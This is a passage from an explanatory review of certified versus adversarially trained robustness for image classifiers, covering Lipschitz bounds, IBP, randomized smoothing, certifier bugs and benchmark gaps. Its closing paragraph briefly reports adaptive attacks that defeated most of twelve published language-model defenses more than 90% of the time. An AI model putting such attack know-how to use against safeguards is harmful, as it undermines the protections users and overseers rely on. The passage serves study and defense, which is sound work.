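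*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) extended the result by showing that any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce can also be produced by a function for which the simple Lipschitz check certifies every robust point. Incomplete verification therefore need not limit a network, as long as training can choose which function to use.

The theorem requires a gap of 2ε between any two images from different classes, including images outside the dataset. Yang and colleagues found that standard datasets are well separated at the usual budgets, but they could measure only the images in those datasets. For the result to mean robustness in the ordinary sense, perturbations within the budget must also leave the correct label unchanged. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues casts some doubt on this for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

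Even if these assumptions hold, training may never find such a function. Calculating f requires the distance to every possible image of each class, but training provides only a sample. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) prove that for any size of training set, there is a family of two-class problems on which every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy, barely better than guessing. Yet every problem in the family has a perfectly robust classifier, and a simple method always learns to classify unaltered inputs perfectly. The result applies to both adversarial and certified training, but the problems are specially built, and the proof does not establish that photographs are like them.

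Leino identified another difficulty, which is that ReLU networks compute functions made of flat pieces, while the points at a fixed distance from a corner form a curve. Suppose the sign of a score, max(x₁, x₂), determines the class, so that the boundary has a corner at the origin. The point (0.8, 0.8) is 1.13 from the boundary, but the score certifies a radius of only 0.8. Two hidden neurons are enough to draw the ideal boundary in this toy problem, but Leino needed about 200 to certify nearly all the points, and 20 were too few. In problems with many dimensions, the shortfall at a corner can be much greater. Leino suggests building networks from smooth functions instead.

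Mangal and colleagues accept that an ideal function may be difficult or even impractical to learn, even though it exists. The theorem shows only that, for well-separated classes, a classifier can in principle be both accurate and provably robust.

### Stable but possibly wrong

In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn that certificates may amount to "security theater". A certificate shows that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. In their example, a classifier that gives every input the same answer would earn a certificate for all of them.

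That classifier's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be only 10%, because the measure counts only correct answers. The objection therefore does not apply to published certified accuracies. Supporters of certification agree that it does apply in use, where no label is available. Wong and Kolter wrote in 2017 that a network "could still be predicting the wrong class" on an image that passes their check.

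If the attacker stays within the certified radius, a certified answer matches the network's answer for the original image, so it can be wrong only if the network was already wrong before the attack. For ordinary incoming images, wrong certified answers therefore can't be more common than errors on unaltered images. A network with 80% clean accuracy might give wrong certified answers for up to one image in five, but no attack within that radius can raise the figure.

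Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacked image can carry a certificate. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius within which the classifier certifies the wrong class. This is compatible with the guarantee that Mangal and colleagues give. Suppose an attacker moves an image by 1.0 and the network then certifies a wrong answer within a radius of 0.3. The original image, which the network classified correctly, lies outside that radius. A certificate of radius 1.0 would have been impossible because it would have covered the original. Users therefore need to compare each certified radius with the largest attack they expect. Cullen and colleagues concede that the prediction cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified radius.

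They add that attackers who can see certificates learn where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Seeing certificates could make attacks beyond the radius easier to find, but the guarantee inside the radius still holds.

Their last concern is that people will trust the word "guaranteed" too much and neglect other protections. This is plausible, but they cite no study of how users understand certificates, and they call for such research. They also accept that partial protection still improves security. Direct replies to the paper are hard to find, though the 2023 paper by Mangal and colleagues had already explained what a certificate guarantees in use and what assumption the guarantee depends on.

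A better-documented reason for caution is that a mathematical guarantee extends to a deployed system only if the software correctly calculates what the theorem requires. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found three exploitable flaws in a published certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks. One bug miscalculated the Lipschitz constant of networks with very small weights, so someone could publish a fragile network that the certifier would declare robust. Brau and colleagues report that, in one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples within that radius were plentiful. Another flaw came from rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved by computer that it is free of all three flaws.

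### Attackers outside the budget

Real attackers can rotate a picture, put a sticker on a road sign or wear patterned glasses to fool face recognition. None of these changes has to be small in an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. An attacker can even get around a certificate for one of these norms with a change that is small only in the other.

The same objection applies to adversarial training when researchers measure it within the same budgets. A high AutoAttack score at 8/255 doesn't show that a model resists rotations or stickers either. Adversarial training has a practical advantage, because developers can train and test against any attack they can run, whereas a proof requires an exact mathematical description of the allowed changes.

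Mangal and colleagues reply that small-norm robustness is a minimum requirement, because a classifier that fails when pixels change imperceptibly is not ready for a setting where attackers can do more. They doubt that anyone can write a general definition of "looks the same to a person" for use in proofs. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

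Supporters of certified defenses also expect methods developed for small norms to carry over to other changes. For rotations, a verifier can bound the angle instead of the pixel values. For text, Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz certificate that counts how many edits a prediction can withstand. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) certify images against an attacker who can change only one small square, but in any way. Their method masks parts of the image, using up to four masks at a time, and checks whether the predictions agree. It can certify images that already contain an adversarial patch. They prove that earlier masking methods cannot do this when the patch has changed the network's answer. On ImageNet, the method reaches 35.1% certified accuracy for patched images at a patch size of 16 pixels. The guarantee assumes that every incoming image is either clean or a clean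 image altered by a single patch.

These extensions address the objection that certification only works for small norms, but each covers a single kind of change that its designers specified in advance. The minimum-requirement argument gives developers a reason to want small-norm robustness, but not a reason to prove it rather than estimate it by attack. The reason to prefer a proof is that it protects against unknown attacks, and the value of that protection depends on how many images the proof covers.

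## How large the gap is and what causes it

On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, the best adversarially trained network withstands attack on about three in four test images, while the best certified network is provably robust on about two in five. The gap is smaller under the ℓ2 norm. On ImageNet, researchers have mostly tested the two kinds of defense at different perturbation sizes, so the gap there is unknown.

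### The latest figures

On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the robustness gap is about 33 points, or 39 if one counts only ReLU networks for the certified score. Wu and colleagues reported the highest attack-tested score, 74.97%. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, reached 35.84% certified accuracy with AD-CERT, a training method for ordinary ReLU networks. They list 40.39% for SortNet, a 2022 network whose layers have a built-in Lipschitz limit in the ℓ∞ norm. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, raised SortNet's score to 41.78% by adding generated images to its training data.

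Under the ℓ2 norm, the strongest Lipschitz-bounded networks come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), but smoothing does better at larger radii. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier voted on it. *DensePure* (2022) repeats the cleaning with different random seeds and takes a further vote, which improves accuracy but multiplies the computation. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the diffusion model itself as the classifier and certified over 70% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5. At almost the same radius, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached about 85% under AutoAttack.

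| Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack | Certified without randomness | Certified by smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 74.97% (Wu and colleagues) | 35.84% (AD-CERT), 40.39% (SortNet), 41.78% (SortNet with generated images) | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | – | 81.7% (LipNeXt) | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 72/255 | – | 68.6% (LipNeXt) | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | – | 55.8% (LipNeXt) | – |
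| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | about 85% (*Better Diffusion Models*) | – | over 70% (Chen and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 71.0% (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*) | – | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 36/255 | – | 41.2% (LipNeXt) | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5 | – | – | 71% (Carlini and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1 | – | 22.4% (LipNeXt) | 54% (Carlini and colleagues) |

At ℓ2 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the gap is at most about 15 points, less than half the gap at ℓ∞ 8/255. But smoothing results are less precise. Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations cover at most 1,000 images because certification is slow, and a sample of that size has a margin of error of about three points.

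The two 71% figures for ImageNet apply to very different attackers, so they don't amount to a tie. Changing every value in an ImageNet photograph by 4/255 gives a total change of ℓ2 length 6.1, about twelve times the radius that Carlini and colleagues certified. The two ImageNet figures for LipNeXt also come from different networks, since Hu and colleagues trained one for each radius.

### Dividing the gap

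AD-CERT makes it possible to divide the CIFAR-10 gap into parts. Melis and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on attacks, then trained a certifiable "student" with the same small seven-layer design to imitate it. They tested both with AutoAttack and gave a verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student certified |
|---|---|---|---|
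| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

For each teacher, the verifier certified none of the first ten images, and Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about 0%. Ten images are weak evidence for that number. If the true certified accuracy were 20%, a sample of ten would still contain no certified image about one time in nine.

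At 8/255, the student's attack score is 0.85 points above its certified accuracy, so better proofs could raise its certified accuracy very little. Its attack score is 5.3 points below the teacher's. The other 33 points of the 39-point gap are between the small teacher, at 41.99%, and Wu and colleagues' network, at 74.97%. Both networks were trained on attacks, so certification does not explain the difference between them.

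One reading is that a network whose robustness must be provable is only about five points less robust than an adversarially trained network of the same size, and that most of the headline gap comes from comparing small networks with large ones. The loss in clean accuracy is larger, since the student classifies 53.69% of unaltered images correctly and the teacher 73.55%.

The other interpretation is that certification itself causes the failure to scale. Adversarial training can produce more robustness with larger networks. IBP's error grows with depth, so a deeper network may be harder to certify even if it is more robust. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the seven-layer network as the de facto standard for testing IBP-based methods.

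The AD-CERT experiment cannot show which reading is right, because it varies the training method but not the network size. Size also doesn't account for all of the 33 points. Generated images alone added 17 points to the PGD accuracy of one of Wu and colleagues' smaller networks. SortNet's improvement of 1.4 points suggests that certified networks have gained less from them at this budget.

### Robustness lost in training

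De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested certified and adversarially trained networks with the same attacks, so weak proofs don't affect the comparison. On CIFAR-10, they compared adversarial training with the best of four certified methods, using a small residual network for both.

| CIFAR-10 budget | Adversarial training | Best certified training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 62.2% | 57.3% | 4.9 |
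| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 49.4% | 41.5% | 7.9 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 30.2% | 32.7% | −2.5 |
| ℓ2 9/255 | 78.3% | 76.7% | 1.6 |
| ℓ2 18/255 | 75.4% | 68.4% | 7.0 |
| ℓ2 36/255 | 70.2% | 55.3% | 14.9 |
| ℓ2 72/255 | 61.4% | 37.0% | 24.4 |

On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, adversarial training led by up to 20 points. On MNIST, it led by 6.5 points at an ℓ2 budget of 0.75, but certified training was ahead at every ℓ∞ budget. At the largest ℓ∞ budget, 0.4, certified training reached 89.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 67.9% for adversarial training.

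Certified training also did slightly better on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the budget where the record gap is wide. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, likewise found that pure IBP training beat training with a ten-step PGD attack at large budgets on CIFAR-10, using shallower networks and longer training. These results support the view that certified training need not sacrifice robustness in small networks. But in De Bartolomeis and colleagues' experiment, the certified networks at 8/255 classified only about 46% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 76% for the adversarially trained network.

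De Bartolomeis and colleagues trace the usual gap to unstable neurons, the ReLUs that an allowed change to the input could switch on or off. A convex relaxation has to approximate only these ReLUs, so the more there are, the more it overestimates the worst-case loss. Training then penalizes the network for outputs that no allowed change could produce, which may make its decision boundary too simple.

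One experiment compared adversarial training with the convex relaxation of Wong and Kolter on an artificial task. The data were 500 points on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, and the network had to tell which sphere each point lay on. As the spheres moved closer together, the relaxation fell behind adversarial training by up to 35 percentage points in robust accuracy and 30 in clean accuracy, and the number of unstable neurons rose. Larger perturbation budgets had similar effects, as did letting the attacker move points in more directions, which made it more likely that one direction led straight to the boundary.

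This evidence is only suggestive, since nobody can change the number of unstable neurons in a network while holding everything else fixed. It also covers only one relaxation, and networks trained with that relaxation had 22.5% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, while methods using the looser IBP bounds did much better.

### Why loose bounds can train better

At large ℓ∞ budgets, training with tighter bounds often gives worse results than training with looser ones, even though tighter bounds exaggerate the worst case less. Melis and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes this to the shape of the loss. Some tight relaxations switch from one straight-line bound to another when a neuron's range changes slightly, so a small adjustment to the weights can make the loss jump. IBP's bounds change continuously, which makes them easier to optimize with gradient descent. Gowal and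 colleagues showed that training also tightens IBP's bounds.

The pattern has exceptions. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that the tighter relaxation of Wong and Kolter usually won under the ℓ2 norm and under the ℓ∞ norm at radius 2/255. IBP fits an ℓ2 ball poorly because it encloses everything in boxes.

IBP alone pushes the network to keep its computed ranges narrow, which costs accuracy. Current methods therefore mix it with an attack. A method called MTL-IBP uses

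L = (1 − α) · loss(attacked image) + α · loss(IBP worst case)

The mixed loss reduces to adversarial training at α = 0 and to IBP training at α = 1. The mixture is no longer an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, but this does not weaken the final certificates, which come from a separate verifier after training. Another method, SABR, computes IBP bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example, so less error builds up from layer to layer.

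AD-CERT keeps the IBP term and replaces the attack term with a comparison between teacher and student. The student receives an attacked image and is trained to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one. Ordinary attack training always rewards a bigger lead for the correct class, but the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student's cat score should ideally exceed its dog score by log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this smoother goal is easier to combine with IBP.

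On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues lowered the weight α from 0.05 to 0.0005. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply because the network had become too hard to verify.

A rival method, CC-DIST, produced a network that withstood attack on more images than AD-CERT's but could be certified on fewer. CC-DIST trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with the same teacher and verifier, its network withstood attack on 69.97% of images, compared with 68.38% for AD-CERT. The verifier certified only 59.80% of images for CC-DIST, compared with 65.20% for AD-CERT.

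### Smoothing and the number of pixels

Smoothing works on networks of any size, but the number of values in an image limits it under ℓ∞ budgets. If an attacker changes each of d values by ε, the change has an ℓ2 length of

ε · √d

A perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε√d, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, d is 3,072 and the maximum length is 1.74. For a 224×224 ImageNet photograph at 4/255, d is 150,528 and the maximum length is 6.1. A smoothed classifier with an ordinary ℓ2 certificate must certify these radii to cover every perturbation the ℓ∞ budget allows.

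With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.74 therefore needs σ of at least 0.46, and the ImageNet radius of 6.1 needs at least 1.6, so the typical noise on ImageNet would exceed the full range from black to white. Large photographs tolerate more noise than small ones because a network can average neighboring pixels, but noise this heavy still destroys most of the detail.

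A different kind of noise would not solve the problem. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that noise guaranteeing ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to d for nearly all pixel values. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that for a broad class of noise that treats each value independently, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves that rate, so other noise in the class can improve on it by at most a constant factor.

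These theorems apply to certificates that treat the network as a black box and must hold whatever the network does. They do not rule out proofs that use information about a particular network. They also do not limit ℓ2 certificates in the same way, which helps explain why smoothing does well in the ℓ2 rows of the table and is missing from the ℓ∞ rows.

### Is the gap closing?

Brau and colleagues write that Lipschitz-bounded networks have been narrowing the gap over the past decade. The figures support this for the ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, certified accuracy rose from 62.6% for a leading 2021 network to 81.7% for LipNeXt.

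At ℓ∞ 8/255 the gap has widened slightly, from about 31 points to 33. The best accuracy under attack rose from 65.87% in 2020 to 74.97% in 2025. Certified accuracy was about 35% in 2021, and SortNet raised it to 40.39% in 2022 and to 41.78% with generated images in 2023. The certified accuracy of ReLU networks has barely changed, from 34.97% with an improved version of IBP in 2021 to 35.84% with AD-CERT in 2026.

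Even the small recent gains are uncertain. Kaulen and colleagues criticize reporting a single setting for each method, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They automatically searched 300 settings for each method on each benchmark, then compared the best trade-offs. At 8/255, plain IBP reached 35.35% certified accuracy, half a point below AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues themselves obtained 35.60% for AD-CERT in a separate comparison with the same settings. On TinyImageNet, better tuning raised MTL-IBP from 27.73% to 30.67%, above AD-CERT's 28.19%.

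Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled, while progress at smaller ones is greater than earlier papers suggested. They found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test images, and they did the same to keep their main results comparable. When they tuned on separate images, the results were almost always worse. The published certified accuracies of IBP-based methods are therefore proven for those test images but probably overstate certified accuracy on new ones.

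Lipschitz-bounded networks seem easier to scale up. Their layers usually rely on matrices that take a lot of computation to keep orthogonal during training. Hu and colleagues update each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, which they approximate with a few matrix products, and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighboring pixels, with shifts of the image features. These changes let them train networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks had at most a few hundred million.

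On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, at ℓ2 radius 1, widening LipNeXt from about 64 million to a billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth stopped helping after 64 layers. On the full dataset, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. At that rate, raising LipNeXt's 22.4% to the 54% that smoothing had reached in 2022 through size alone would take many more doublings.

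On CIFAR-10, a larger network helps only with enough data. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Adding generated images raised the larger network's certified accuracy to 54.9%. Altstidl and colleagues found that the networks that gained most from generated images were those with the largest difference between training and test accuracy. More data reduces overfitting, but does less for a network that cannot fit its training images. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* argues that Lipschitz-bounded networks have trouble fitting their training images because the limit on their sensitivity also limits the functions they can represent.

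### Today's large models

Large language models depend on attention layers, which combine parts of the input using weights computed from products of the input's own values. The larger those values, the more sensitive the layer can become, which is why standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt borrows other features of these models but uses fixed shifts in place of attention. Developers can still adversarially train language models on harmful prompts found by automated search or on small changes to the models' internal activations. Such training makes known attacks less successful, but its record against new ones is poor. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve recent defenses for language models, some of which relied on training against attacks. They adapted their methods to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time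 against most of them, although most of the papers proposing the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.
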